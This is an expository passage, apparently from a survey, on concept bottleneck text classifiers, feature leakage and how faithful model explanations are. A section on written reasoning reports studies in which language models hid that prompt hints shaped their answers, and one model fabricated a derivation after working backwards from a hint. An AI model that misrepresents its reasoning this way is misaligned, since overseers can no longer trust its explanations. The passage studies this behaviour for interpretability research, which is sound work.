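If the category loss were the only thing that counted, an adapter could spread the same evidence over dozens of nearly identical features. Ranjbar and colleagues add up to six penalties, called regularisers, to the loss. Between them, these favour:

- few active features
- evidence concentrated on a few features in each text
- selective gates
- little duplication between features
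- coherent scores across tokens
- a pattern of feature use that suits the task

Each penalty has its own weight, and not every task uses all of them. In emotion classification, for example, pushing the network too hard to use many different features made its predictions worse, because related emotions share much of their evidence.

To test the penalties, Ranjbar and colleagues trained a similar classifier without them. On AG News, its ten most strongly used features carried about 10% of the total activation, compared with 50% when the penalties were used. The average correlation between features was 0.45 without the penalties and 0.20 with them. The penalties therefore produce a shorter and less repetitive set of features to look at, but they can't ensure that any of the features corresponds to an idea a person would recognise.

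Naming the features is the last step. For each feature, a program collects the words and phrases with the strongest scores, phrases that set the feature apart from others, and some typical texts. Two language models suggest names based on this material, and a third judges their suggestions. Since the scores can be negative, the two ends of a feature's scale may need different names.

Training a CB-LLM brings each score closer to what its name describes, whereas in Ranjbar and colleagues' classifier the name is a hypothesis about a score that already exists. Changing the name would not affect the classifier. They therefore treat the names as aids to inspection and acknowledge that some features may have no clean human name.

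### Restricting the final predictor or the whole network

Ranjbar and colleagues call their design a "prediction-path bottleneck" and distinguish it from a "strict sequential bottleneck". In a twelve-layer backbone with adapters at layers 4, 8 and 12, for example, the adapter at layer 4 computes feature scores, but layer 5 still receives the complete hidden states from layer 4. The same happens at layer 8. Only the final predictor is restricted to the features. In a strict sequential bottleneck, layer 5 would receive only the feature scores from layer 4, or something computed from them.

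The difference shows when someone changes a score. If a moderator sets an "insult" feature at layer 4 to zero, that feature no longer contributes directly to the decision. But the scores at layers 8 and 12 stay the same, because the backbone computed them from unchanged hidden states. If those layers also have features that respond to insults, the classifier may still label the comment toxic. In a strict design, the later layers would have to work from the changed score.

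CB-LLMs and C3M also restrict only the final predictor. This guarantees that two texts with identical scores get the same category, but it doesn't limit how the backbone computes the scores.

Bidusa and Markovitch (2025), in *Concept Layers*, put the restriction inside the network. They cut a trained model in two and insert the features at the cut. The second part of the model expects hidden states, so the inserted layer has to convert the scores back into one. In their experiments, the model had six layers and hidden states of 384 numbers, the cut was between the fifth and sixth layers, and there were 100 features. (They also tested a version with a second cut, one layer earlier.)

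They obtain a direction for each feature by running its name through the first part of the model and scaling the resulting hidden state to length 1. If the rows of the table M are these 100 directions, then

scores = M h

rebuilt hidden state = M⁺ M h

where M⁺, the pseudo-inverse of M, gives the best reconstruction that is possible from the scores. Whatever part of h can't be expressed as a combination of the 100 directions is lost. The layer has no parameters to train. The second part of the model does need some training to cope with the loss, and it learns to reproduce the hidden states of the original model as closely as it can. The first part must stay frozen, because the directions were computed with it and would no longer match if it changed. This training took between five and eight hours on one graphics processor.

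The features are Wikipedia categories, which a program selects without a language model or any human labels. It starts with broad categories and works its way down to subcategories. For each subcategory it computes

gain = variance of the texts' scores on the subcategory − variance of their scores on the parent category

A category doesn't help distinguish texts that all score about the same on it, so the program favors subcategories with a large gain. It gradually relaxes its selection criteria until it has 100 features. For Yelp reviews, these include "Nightclubs", "Vegetarian cuisine" and "Potato museums".

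These are all subjects that a review might be about, and none of the 100 features represents praise or complaint. But the modified model was as good as the original at telling favourable reviews from unfavourable ones, so information about the reviewer's opinion must have passed through the scores for subjects. This is possible because the reconstruction preserves everything about the hidden state that lies along the 100 directions or any combination of them, whatever the directions are called. A strict bottleneck therefore limits how much information gets through, but the features' names don't determine which information it is.

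Bidusa and Markovitch's design restricts more of the network than a CB-LLM does, but its last stage is also harder to follow. The features pass through another layer of the language model and then a separate small neural network, which assigns the category. A reader therefore can't check a short sum, which is the easiest part of a CB-LLM to inspect.

One can also build bottlenecks into a language model from the start instead of adding them later. *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* (2026) does this for a model about the size of OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 and presents the result as a proof of concept.

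### Weights that change from text to text

A single number per feature can be too little information for accurate predictions. De Santis, Ciravegna and colleagues (2024), in *Self-supervised Interpretable Concept-based Models for Text Classification*, give each feature an embedding as well, which is a longer row of numbers without names. In the linear version of their model, the final predictor is still a weighted sum of the feature scores:

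output = w₁(x) × score₁ + w₂(x) × score₂ + … + b(x)

But the weights vary from text to text. A small neural network computes each feature's weight, between −1 and 1, from that feature's embedding. Another small network computes b from all the embeddings.

In the fraud filter, "asks for a password" could then have a weight of 0.9 in an email from a stranger and 0.1 in an email from the company's own IT department, which might well be sensible. The user would still get a short sum for each email and could check it, but couldn't check where its weights came from. Two emails with identical scores could now get different verdicts because of their embeddings, which nobody can read. The term b(x) can even produce a positive verdict when every feature score is zero. By the definition used for the fraud filter, the embeddings are a side channel, although the explanation looks just like that of an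 ordinary bottleneck classifier.

De Santis and colleagues train some versions on human feature labels. In the self-supervised version, the language model Mixtral 8x7B is the backbone and also proposes and scores the features in response to prompts. For posts about depression, it proposed six: self-deprecation, loss of interest, hopelessness, sleep disturbances, appetite changes and fatigue. This version needs neither human feature labels nor a second model. But Mixtral is far larger than BERT and has to answer questions about every new text, so most of the computation required for prompting remains.

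### Features found by a sparse autoencoder

Instead of teaching a network new features, a developer can look for features that it has already learned. These are hard to find in the hidden states directly, because a single number in a hidden state often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that splits the hidden state into many parts, of which only a few are active at any time. It consists of two steps:

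z = σ(W₁h + b₁)

rebuilt h = W₂z + b₂

The row z is usually longer than h, and in one common version the function σ keeps only the k largest entries and sets the others to zero. Training makes the rebuilt hidden state as close as possible to the original. Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026), in *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, applied a sparse autoencoder to a classifier that sorts news articles by topic. One feature they found responds to sports statistics.

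Kerrigan and colleagues use the autoencoder to study a finished classifier, which still makes its decisions as before, so the autoencoder isn't yet a bottleneck. Le Bail, Dentan and colleagues (2025) come somewhat closer to one in *Unveiling Decision-Making in LLMs for Text Classification*. They train an autoencoder together with a small classifier that receives only some of the autoencoder's features, and in their comparisons they extract 20 features. The small classifier learns to copy the original model's decisions, right or wrong. A penalty discourages features that are active in more than a tenth of the sentences, since a feature that is nearly always active explains very little.

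Le Bail and colleagues then tested how much of the original model's decision these features capture. They replaced the model's hidden state with one rebuilt from the features alone and ran the rest of the model as usual. The decision stayed the same for 96% to 98% of the texts, depending on the backbone. In the other cases, it depended on information that the features had missed. The original model can still use that information, so the features provide a rather accurate explanation, but a post hoc one.

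Stammer, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *ANYBOTTLE*, turn autoencoder features into an actual bottleneck, with a final predictor that receives nothing else. The main difficulty is choosing among them. On AG News, 31,477 of the autoencoder's features were active, and no one could inspect that many. The method selects a small subset with the help of a "teacher", which is an ordinary neural classifier trained on the same frozen backbone. Each round adds one feature:

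1. The program predicts the teacher's outputs from the features selected so far and finds the texts with the largest errors.
2. In these texts, it looks for tokens that influence the teacher but not the current bottleneck.
3. It makes a shortlist of features that are active on those tokens.
4. It adds the feature that accounts for most of the remaining error and retrains the final predictor.

For step 4, it scores each candidate j by

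‖c_jᵀR‖ / ‖c_j‖

where c_j lists how active the feature is in every text, and R contains the remaining errors for every text and category. The score is high if the feature tends to be active where the bottleneck is wrong in the same direction. Dividing by ‖c_j‖ prevents a feature from winning only because its activations are large.

The procedure resembles the Text Bottleneck Model, which also looks for new features where the current ones fail, but it selects from existing candidates instead of having GPT-4 think of them. The method selected about 94 features for AG News and 100 for PubMed-20k, a dataset of sentences from medical abstracts, and was about as accurate as the teacher on both.

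After the selection, the program retrains the final predictor while hiding a random number of the last features added. The predictor learns to give reasonable answers from only the first ten or the first fifty features. For an easy text, it can stop as soon as its confidence is high enough, so the user has fewer features to read.

The features get names only after this step. Stammer and colleagues recommend that a person check any names a program suggests, which is feasible for a hundred features but not for thirty thousand. They also point out that the method selects features for agreeing with the teacher. If the teacher relies on a misleading shortcut, the bottleneck will probably include it, though a reader is more likely to notice it there. If the autoencoder has no feature for something the teacher uses, the method can't add one.

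MIT News' *Improving AI models’ ability to explain their predictions* describes a method for images that names the features before the final training. A sparse autoencoder finds the features, and a language model that can process images names them. The same language model then marks which of the named features are present in each training image, and a new bottleneck layer learns from these labels. The names therefore influence the scores, as they do in a CB-LLM. Each prediction may use only five features.

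### The designs side by side

The table lists the designs that use their features to make decisions, and omits the two that use autoencoders only to study an existing classifier.

| Design | Who picks the features | Who labels the texts for them | Where the bottleneck sits |
|---|---|---|---|
| C3M (Tan and colleagues) | People, then ChatGPT | People for some texts, ChatGPT for the rest | Between the backbone and the final predictor |
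| CB-LLM (*Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*) | ChatGPT, separately for each category | A small similarity model, with corrections based on the category | Between the backbone and the final predictor |
| Gated Concept Adapters (Ranjbar and colleagues) | Nobody in advance; they form during training, and language models name them later | Nobody | Between several backbone layers and the final predictor; the backbone itself is unrestricted |
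| Concept Layers (Bidusa and Markovitch) | A search through Wikipedia categories | Nobody; the scores are similarities inside the model | Inside the network; later layers receive only the rebuilt hidden state |
| Linear model with feature embeddings (De Santis and colleagues) | People or the backbone | People or the backbone | Before the final sum, but unnamed embeddings set the weights |
| AnyBottle (Stammer and colleagues) | A program that compares the bottleneck with a teacher | Nobody; the scores come from a sparse autoencoder | Between the frozen backbone and the final predictor |

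## What the structure guarantees compared with explaining an ordinary model afterwards

For all their differences, bottleneck classifiers owe their reputation for transparency to one argument:

1. The category depends on the text only through the feature scores.
2. The scores measure what the feature names describe.
3. A person can follow how the final predictor turns the scores into a category.

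If all of this is true, a person can see why the classifier made its decision.

The architecture secures only the first premise, and only if there is no side channel, such as the unnamed embeddings in the linear model of De Santis and colleagues. Nobody has to test it on emails. If the program passes three scores to the final predictor and nothing else, then nothing else about the email can influence the verdict. Barbiero and colleagues write the condition as

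I(Y; X | C) = 0

where X is the input, C the feature scores and Y the category. The left-hand side measures how much X still reveals about Y to someone who already knows C.

Whether a person can follow the final predictor depends on its form and size. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) cites the rule of thumb that people can handle seven items at once, give or take two. The fraud filter's three features are well within that limit, but the 476 features that *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* uses for DBpedia far exceed it. A program could show just the five largest contributions, but then the displayed numbers would no longer add up to the logit.

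The premise about names needs a different kind of evidence. Suppose a programming mistake swaps the labels "time pressure" and "asks for a password" in the fraud filter. Every score, weight and verdict stays the same, and the sum is just as easy to follow, but the explanation is now wrong. Barbiero and colleagues construct a similar case in which the features "zero" and "one" have swapped meanings and the classifier still identifies even numbers correctly. High accuracy can't show that the names are right. Someone has to compare the scores with the texts, and even scores that look right may carry extra information through leakage.

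### Exact contributions from opaque scores

With a linear final predictor, the logit is

b + w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ

where b is the bias, each c is a feature score and each w is its weight. Every score appears in exactly one term. Setting the score cⱼ to zero therefore changes the logit by exactly wⱼcⱼ, whatever the other scores are. The 2.4 that "asks for a password" added in the fraud filter involves no estimation or sampling.

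The features' contributions add up for the logit but not for the probability, because the logistic function is curved. Removing the password request from the example email lowers the fraud probability from 0.88 to 0.39, a drop of 0.49. Removing only the time pressure lowers it by 0.34. Removing both lowers it by 0.78, which is less than the sum of the separate drops, 0.83.

A feature's contribution also depends on the baseline it is measured against. The time pressure in the email contributed 2 × 0.9 = 1.8 compared with an email that has none. If the average email in this inbox scores 0.6 for time pressure, the contribution compared with the average is 2 × (0.9 − 0.6) = 0.6. Both figures are exact. With more than two categories, a reader also has to compare a feature's contributions across categories, since a feature that adds 1.2 to every logit has no effect on the outcome.

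None of this explains the scores themselves. The exact part of the explanation begins only after the opaque extractor has finished.

### Many opaque judgements instead of one

Wang and colleagues argue that a classifier that queries a language model about each feature contains "K sub-classifications, each as opaque as the original label". By this argument, a fraud filter with 30 features would replace one opaque judgement with 30. The criticism applies equally to a trained bottleneck layer, whose scores also come from a large network.

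The best reply is that smaller questions are easier to check. Someone reading an email may not be able to tell whether it is fraudulent, since that depends on who sent it and why, but she can tell whether it asks for a password. If the filter got this wrong, she can correct that specific error without knowing how the extractor made it. Wang and colleagues base their standard of auditability on this idea, requiring each feature to come with a fixed rule that anyone can apply to new texts without access to the model or its training code.

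The reply depends on the features being easier to judge than the label. "Asks for a password" is easier to judge than "fraud", but "hostile" is hardly easier than "hate speech", and "overall restaurant quality" is practically the same question as the star rating. Checking also takes time, and someone who has to verify 30 scores for every email might as well read the email and decide herself.

Checking a score also doesn't reveal why the extractor gave it. An extractor might detect password requests by the logo of a particular bank, and its scores would look correct until fraudsters impersonated another bank. A reader can inspect every step from text to verdict only when a feature is computed by a simple mechanical rule, such as a regular expression.

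### Rudin's case against explaining afterwards

The alternative is to leave the end-to-end model as it is and add a post hoc explanation. One common kind gives each word an importance score. A program might delete random words from an email, record how the model's fraud probability changes, and fit a small linear model to the results. The weight of "password" in this linear model is its importance score. The widely used methods LIME and SHAP both produce simple models of this sort. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) note in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* that these simple models are tied to the original model by predicting its behaviour on inputs similar to the one being explained.

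Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that this tie is too weak for decisions with serious consequences, such as those about bail or medical treatment. She reasons that if an explanation matched the original model perfectly, nobody would need the original. An explanation used alongside the original must therefore be wrong in some cases. If it agrees with the model 90% of the time, it is wrong 10% of the time, and the user doesn't know when.

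A model built to explain another model can match all of its outputs and still use different features. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary system that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS's predictions, found that the linear model depended on race, and concluded that COMPAS did too. But race correlates with age and criminal history, so COMPAS could have produced the same pattern without using race.

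She also objects that highlighting shows which parts of the input a model uses, but not how it uses them. In one of her examples, the highlighted parts of a photograph are nearly the same for "Siberian husky" as for "transverse flute". The equivalent for text would be a program that highlights "password" both in an email requesting a password and in one warning against sharing it.

Rudin recommends using models whose explanation is the computation itself. She considers it a myth that such models must be less accurate, especially for structured data with meaningful features. On records from one Florida county, three short rules about age, sex and earlier offences predicted new arrests about as well as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. She suggests that such results occur because a limited dataset usually allows many models with nearly the same accuracy, and a large, varied set of them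 probably includes one that people can understand.

This argument doesn't carry over directly to text, because an email doesn't arrive as a table of meaningful features. In a bottleneck classifier, an opaque extractor has to produce them first. Rudin's own example for images has the same structure. In it, a network compares parts of a photograph with typical examples, such as the head of a clay-colored sparrow, and adds up the weighted similarities. She rightly says that these similarities are the model's actual computation, but the network also learns how to measure similarity, and a reader can't follow that part.

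### Written reasoning

A language model can also explain itself in words, either by writing out its reasoning before it answers (a chain of thought) or by justifying its answer afterwards. Only reasoning written beforehand could have produced the answer, because the model generates its answer from everything written so far, but that includes the original text as well as the reasoning. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes two paths, one from the prompt through the reasoning to the answer and another directly from the prompt to the answer. The direct path is a side channel, which a strict bottleneck closes and ordinary written reasoning leaves open.

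Researchers often test for the direct path by adding a hint to the prompt, such as "the answer is C". If the hint changes the model's answer, a faithful explanation should mention it. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reviews results from 2025 in which Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged such hints about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. In another case, a model received a trigonometry problem with the hint that the answer was 4. It wrote a derivation that ended in 4, but an analysis of its internal computation showed it had worked backwards from the hint.

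Hint tests can overstate the problem, as Barez and colleagues acknowledge, and the results vary widely. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a misleading hint had influenced one of 12 openly available reasoning models. The model acknowledged the hint only in its preliminary thinking, not in the answer users normally see, in 55.4% of cases, and mentioned it in neither place in 11.8%. By this count, the thinking text disclosed the hint in nearly nine cases out of ten, so the choice of models and hints evidently matters a lot. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) sums up the research by calling reasoning models more faithful than other language models but far from perfect.

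Even when every step in a chain of thought is genuine, a reader may not be able to tell which steps mattered. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) measured how much each step mattered in mathematics problems. They stopped the chain of thought after each step, let the model continue 50 times from there, and counted how often it reached its original answer. In one geometry problem, the model twice wrote that it might have made an error. The first remark changed nothing, but the second raised the probability of the final answer from about 52% to 94%. Language models asked to identify the important steps from the text did better than a simple baseline but fell well short of what was possible. In a linear bottleneck classifier, by contrast, anyone can read each feature's importance off the sum.

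Barez and colleagues set four conditions for faithful reasoning. Each step must affect the conclusion, the conclusion must actually result from the steps, no critical cause may be missing, and the reasoning must be sound. For the step from scores to category, the weighted sum meets the first three conditions by construction, but it doesn't guarantee sound reasoning. For example, the fraud filter's weight of −2.5 for an earlier conversation is visible, but the filter still lets through a thief who has taken over a colleague's account.

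*Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that training made written explanations more faithful, and that the gains carried over to classification tasks outside the training data. Because the truly faithful explanations are unknown, the training examples came from a method that estimates which words influenced the model. The model therefore learned to agree with another post hoc explanation.

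The same doubts apply to the reasoning that GPT-4 writes before it scores a feature in a Text Bottleneck Model.

### Descriptions of internal activations

A newer method attempts to translate the hidden states, also called activations, into English. In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic introduced it in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. It requires two further language models. The verbalizer V turns a hidden state h into a short description, and the reconstructor R tries to recover h from the description alone. Training minimises the average of

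‖h − R(V(h))‖²

which is the squared distance between the original and the reconstruction. For Anthropic's models, the descriptions preserved enough to account for 60% to 80% of the variation between hidden states.

This ties the description to the hidden state but not to the decision, because the original model keeps computing from its own hidden state and never uses the description. In this respect the method resembles a sparse autoencoder used only to study a finished classifier.

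Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that reconstructing a hidden state from a description is the wrong test of whether the description explains it. A description can contain enough information to identify the state and still be wrong about what the state does. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) similarly distinguishes claims that are true of a hidden state from claims about what the model later does with it. Someone who wants to know why a model classified an email as fraud needs the second kind of claim.

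Changing the description is a better test. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to complete a rhyme with "rabbit", Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited the description to refer to a mouse instead. They reconstructed hidden states from the original and edited descriptions and added the difference to the model's own hidden state. This changed the rhyme as intended roughly half the time. The descriptions therefore have some connection to what the model does, but a much looser one than the scores in a bottleneck classifier, where editing a score always changes the logit by a known amount.

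The descriptions also include invented details. For a passage about Korean historical records, one named a source that doesn't appear in the passage. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise reading the descriptions for general themes and confirming important findings by other methods. They also acknowledge that the verbalizer is itself a black box and could produce conclusions that the hidden state doesn't contain.

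Another worry is that a verbalizer may simply describe the input. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) tested earlier methods and found that a model could do about as well on some of the usual tests by reconstructing the input text and answering from that. The newer method must use more than the input text, because in *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a verbalizer gave three different answers for three differently trained versions of a model processing the same text.

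### Whether an imperfect explanation is good enough

Rudin's argument shows that a post hoc explanation must leave something out or get something wrong, but not that it is useless. Barez and colleagues, despite their criticism of written reasoning, cite the philosopher Will Fleisher's view that an idealised account of a model may be enough for understanding it. On this view, an explanation has to get the important causes right but may simplify the rest, just as an underground map distorts distances and still shows passengers where to change trains.

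Mayne and colleagues provide some empirical support. They gave 18 language models yes/no classification tasks, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and asked for an explanation of each answer. Other language models then had to predict the first model's answer for a similar case, with and without the explanation. The measure of success was

(accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

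which is the share of prediction errors that the explanation removes. If accuracy rises from 80% to 85%, for example, the result is 25%. The actual results ranged from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanations also helped more than explanations by other models that had given the same answer, even stronger ones, so they apparently contain some real information about how the model decides.

But between 5% and 15% of the explanations were so misleading that all five predicting models got the similar case wrong. In one moral dilemma, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 let a car continue straight and explained that it would not take active measures. When the sexes of the people at risk were swapped, it chose to swerve. A reader of the original explanation would have had no reason to expect this, which is the danger Rudin describes.

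A linear bottleneck classifier would score 100% on this test if the predictor received the weights and the feature scores for the similar case. A predictor given only the text would have to guess the scores and could get them wrong. The explanation "fraud, mainly because it asks for a password" is therefore also an idealisation, because it omits everything the extractor did.

The two approaches still differ in practice when an explanation looks wrong. If a post hoc explanation attributes a fraud verdict to a password request that isn't in the email, either the classifier or the explanation may be at fault, and Rudin points out that the user has two models to troubleshoot. If a bottleneck classifier gives the same email a high score for "asks for a password", the faulty score is part of the classifier, and correcting it changes the sum that decides the verdict.

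## Leakage: information that passes through the features unnoticed

A feature score can look correct and still carry information that the feature's name doesn't mention. Suppose a fraud filter has a single feature, "time pressure", with a weight of 100 and a bias of −55. Two emails both urge the reader to act today, and the extractor gives them scores of 0.51 and 0.59:

| Email | Score | Logit | Fraud probability |
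|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.51 | 100 × 0.51 − 55 = −4 | 0.02 |
| Second | 0.59 | 100 × 0.59 − 55 = 4 | 0.98 |

Anyone reading the scores would say that both emails contain time pressure, but the filter lets the first one through and blocks the second. The gap of 0.08 might reflect slightly greater urgency or something else that affects the extractor's output, such as spelling mistakes. If it reflects spelling mistakes, the final predictor has learned to detect them through a score called "time pressure". This is an example of leakage, which is information in the feature scores that the classifier uses for its decision but that the feature names don't describe.

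The filter has no side channel, so the category still depends on the text only through the score. But the score does not measure what its name describes. Hard scores solve the problem in this case because both emails get a 1, so both logits are 45 and the filter has to treat them alike.

A weight of 100 would make a careful reader suspicious, but a filter with more features can produce the same logits without any single weight or score looking odd. If the filter has 100 features, each with a weight of 1, and keeps the bias of −55, an email that scores 0.51 on every feature has a logit of −4, and one that scores 0.59 on every feature has a logit of 4.

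### The first findings

Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, used the knee x-rays of Koh and colleagues to train classifiers with only one of the ten features. They compared these with an "oracle" that received the true value of the same feature. If a classifier's score for the feature contains only what the feature's name describes, the classifier should not beat the oracle by much.

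The jointly trained classifiers beat the oracle for every feature, with typical errors of 0.44 to 0.50 grades against the oracle's 0.59 to 0.80. With the tenth feature alone, joint training reached 0.44, while the oracle's error was 0.80. Using all ten features lowered the jointly trained model's error only to 0.42, so a single score already contained most of the network's information about the grade. With sequential and independent training, the errors stayed close to the oracle's. Margeloiu and colleagues concluded that independent training might be the only one of the three methods that works as intended.

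Joint training rewards the extractor for putting information about the category into the scores, but training the extractor without any reference to the category isn't enough to prevent leakage. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed this in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*. Their classifier had to tell whether a handwritten digit was odd or even, using two features, "is a 4" and "is a 5". They removed every 4 and 5 from the data, so both features were absent from every image and a classifier using the true values could only guess, with an accuracy of 50%. When they trained the extractor first and then fitted the final predictor to its soft scores, accuracy was 69%.

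This happens because a soft score reflects how far an image lies from the extractor's boundary between "4" and "not a 4". Some digits look more like a 4 than others, even when none of them is a 4. The scores for "is a 4" therefore put the images in a rough order, which correlated with their position along the main direction in which they differed (−0.72). That position alone predicted odd or even with 86% accuracy.

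The amount of leakage can depend on technical details unrelated to the features. In another test by Mahinpei and colleagues, on invented data, the true features predicted the category with 74.5% accuracy and the soft scores with 95.9%. When they passed the scores through a logistic function to keep them between 0 and 1, accuracy fell to 89.5%. They warn against drawing conclusions about the world from such results. If a score for "increased tremors" predicts Parkinson's disease well, the tremors themselves may still have little to do with it.

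A third experiment tested an incomplete feature list. Each case consisted of three independent numbers, and the category was "yes" if at least two were positive. The bottleneck had features only for the signs of the first two numbers. Half the time these signs agree and settle the category. Otherwise the third number decides, and a classifier given only the first two signs has to guess, so its accuracy can't exceed 75%. But jointly trained classifiers with a low weight on the feature loss exceeded 90%, because the two feature scores also carried information about the third number.

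Mahinpei and colleagues then added a third, unlabelled unit to the bottleneck, hoping that it would encode the missing feature and that the other two units would no longer do so. This didn't reliably work. In some runs the new unit contained information about the first two numbers, and the scores for those two still contained information about the third.

In *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022), Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez confirmed that training the predictor on soft scores improves classification but makes the scores less accurate and corrections less useful. They attributed this trade-off to an insufficient feature list and an extractor too simple for its task. Their alternative predicts the features one after another, so that each prediction can take account of the earlier ones, and adds a side channel so that information missing from the list is at least in a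 known place.

### Why hard scores are only a partial remedy

Rounding the scores works well against leakage when there are few features. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) used invented datasets whose features are unrelated to the category. Soft scores still gave high accuracy, but rounding them lowered it to about 50%, as expected with uninformative features.

With many features, the picture changes. Mahinpei and colleagues took images of the digits 0, 1, 6 and 7 and made up features with no meaning at all. Each one was a random flat cut through the space of possible pixel values, and an image had the feature if it fell on one side of the cut. A neural network then had to predict odd or even from these features:

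| Number of random features | Accuracy with hard values | Accuracy with soft scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8% | 59.2% |
| 2 | 65.3% | 71.6% |
| 5 | 72.2% | 80.6% |
| 10 | 73.3% | 82.7% |
| 50 | 78.2% | 89.7% |
| 100 | 78.3% | 92.4% |

A similar network that received all the pixels reached 99%. Soft scores always did better, but even the hard values came well above chance.

One arbitrary yes/no question about an image of a digit reveals little, but two images with the same answers to fifty such questions are probably similar, and similar images often show the same digit. An email filter could similarly combine features such as "has more than 200 words", "contains a semicolon" and "mentions a weekday". None of these concerns fraud, but twenty yes/no features allow more than a million combinations, and one of those might identify the template that one gang of fraudsters uses.

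Every hard value here is correct and contains only what its definition describes, so strictly speaking nothing leaks. The practical problem is still the same, because the classifier is accurate for a reason that no feature name describes.

Hard scores can also leak in the strict sense, through their errors. Suppose, for example, that half of all fraudulent emails and half of all legitimate ones create time pressure, so the true feature is useless for telling them apart. The language model that scores the feature processes the whole email, and other signs of a scam may make it more likely to answer "yes". Suppose it marks time pressure in 80% of the fraudulent emails and 50% of the legitimate ones. In an inbox with equal numbers of each, a filter using only this hard score would be right 65% of the time, compared with 50% using the true feature.

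*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) proposes reducing leakage by changing how the model is trained. An ordinary bottleneck learns to predict each feature from its score, and the proposed model also learns to predict the score from the feature. If "time pressure" is recorded only as present in both example emails, the best prediction is the same number for both, and training moves the scores of 0.51 and 0.59 towards it. With yes/no features, a strong version of this training would make the soft scores behave much like hard ones, and would remove real differences in degree along with the leakage.

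### Measuring how much leaks

Researchers now define leakage with mutual information, I(A; B), which is how much one quantity reveals about another. Let Cᵢ be the true value of feature i, Ĉᵢ its score, and Y the category. There is leakage about the category if

I(Ĉᵢ; Y) > I(Cᵢ; Y)

and leakage between features i and j if

I(Ĉᵢ; Cⱼ) > I(Cᵢ; Cⱼ)

A model's score for a feature can carry more information about the label than the true feature does. Suppose every email in an inbox creates time pressure and half are fraudulent. The true feature carries 0 bits of information about fraud because it never varies. If the model scores every legitimate email 0.51 for time pressure and every fraudulent one 0.59, the score carries 1 bit, which is the complete answer to a yes/no question with even odds.

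In *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2026) turned these two comparisons into the concepts-task leakage score and the interconcept leakage score. They report that these scores strongly predict how a model behaves under interventions, better than earlier measures do.

It makes sense that leakage would make corrections to the scores less effective. If the score for "time pressure" also reveals whether an email asks for a password, a person who sets "asks for a password" to 0 removes only part of the evidence, and the rest remains in a score she had no reason to change. Leakage about the category can do similar damage, because replacing a score with its true value also deletes hidden information that the predictor had learned to rely on.

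Parisini and colleagues examined Concept Embedding Models as a case study. These models give each feature an unnamed embedding, much as De Santis and colleagues do. The models leak information about the category by design, but the measures also showed unintended leakage between the features.

Soft scores vary continuously, so researchers can only estimate the mutual information from a sample, and on real data they don't know its true value. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) therefore tests its own measure on artificial data. A small neural network generates the categories from the true features and a separate leakage term, and the experimenters control how much information goes into each. A sound measure should rise and fall with the amount of information in the leakage term.

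Developers without such tools can fit the final predictor once to soft scores and once to hard ones and compare the accuracies, a simpler check that follows from the work of Mahinpei and colleagues. A large gap may mean that the features are irrelevant to the category, like "is a 4" and "is a 5", and that the developer needs a new list. Or the features may be relevant but too coarse, in which case experts could split them into more precise ones. The check isn't conclusive, because soft scores also convey legitimate differences in degree.

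The known causes of leakage also suggest some precautions. Giving the feature loss more weight, or training the extractor independently, reduces the pressure on the extractor to encode the category in its scores. A more complete list of features leaves less additional information that could leak. Making the scores uncorrelated is a weaker safeguard, because uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other. Mahinpei and colleagues found that in a model trained this way, each feature still revealed the others.

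### Limiting how many features each category may use

A long feature list can make even an untrained bottleneck accurate. Suppose a hidden state consists of only two numbers, h₁ and h₂, and two meaningless features are

a = 2h₁ + h₂

b = h₁ − h₂

Then h₁ = (a + b)/3 and h₂ = (a − 2b)/3. The two features contain the complete hidden state, whatever they are called, and a linear predictor can do anything with them that it could do with h₁ and h₂.

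Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, proved a general version. If the hidden state has d numbers and the bottleneck has k features with random weights, the expected squared error in copying a linear classifier with weights w is at most

λ_max × (1 − k/d) × ‖w‖²

for k below d, and zero from k = d onwards. (λ_max measures how widely the hidden states vary.) The bound falls in a straight line as the list grows.

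The proof isn't specific to images. In the standard version of BERT, d is 768, so 768 random features would keep everything a linear classifier could use. With 476 features, the length of the DBpedia list in *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, the bound falls to 38% of its starting value. The theorem doesn't apply exactly to that paper's classifier, which replaces negative scores with zero, but it shows why high accuracy with hundreds of soft features is little evidence that their names are right.

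Comparisons of accuracy between bottleneck classifiers have the same problem. If one uses 5 features per category and another uses 200, the second may win because more of the hidden state gets through, even if its features are worse. Srivastava and colleagues therefore propose to compare models at the same "number of effective concepts", or NEC:

NEC = number of non-zero weights in the final predictor / number of categories

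A news classifier with four topics and 20 non-zero weights has an NEC of 5. Developers can lower the NEC by shortening the list of features or by increasing the penalty that pushes weights to zero.

The accuracies below are for image classifiers at an NEC of 5. Label-free CBM is an earlier automatic method. VLG-CBM, by Srivastava and colleagues, uses an object detector to check whether a feature is visible in a training image.

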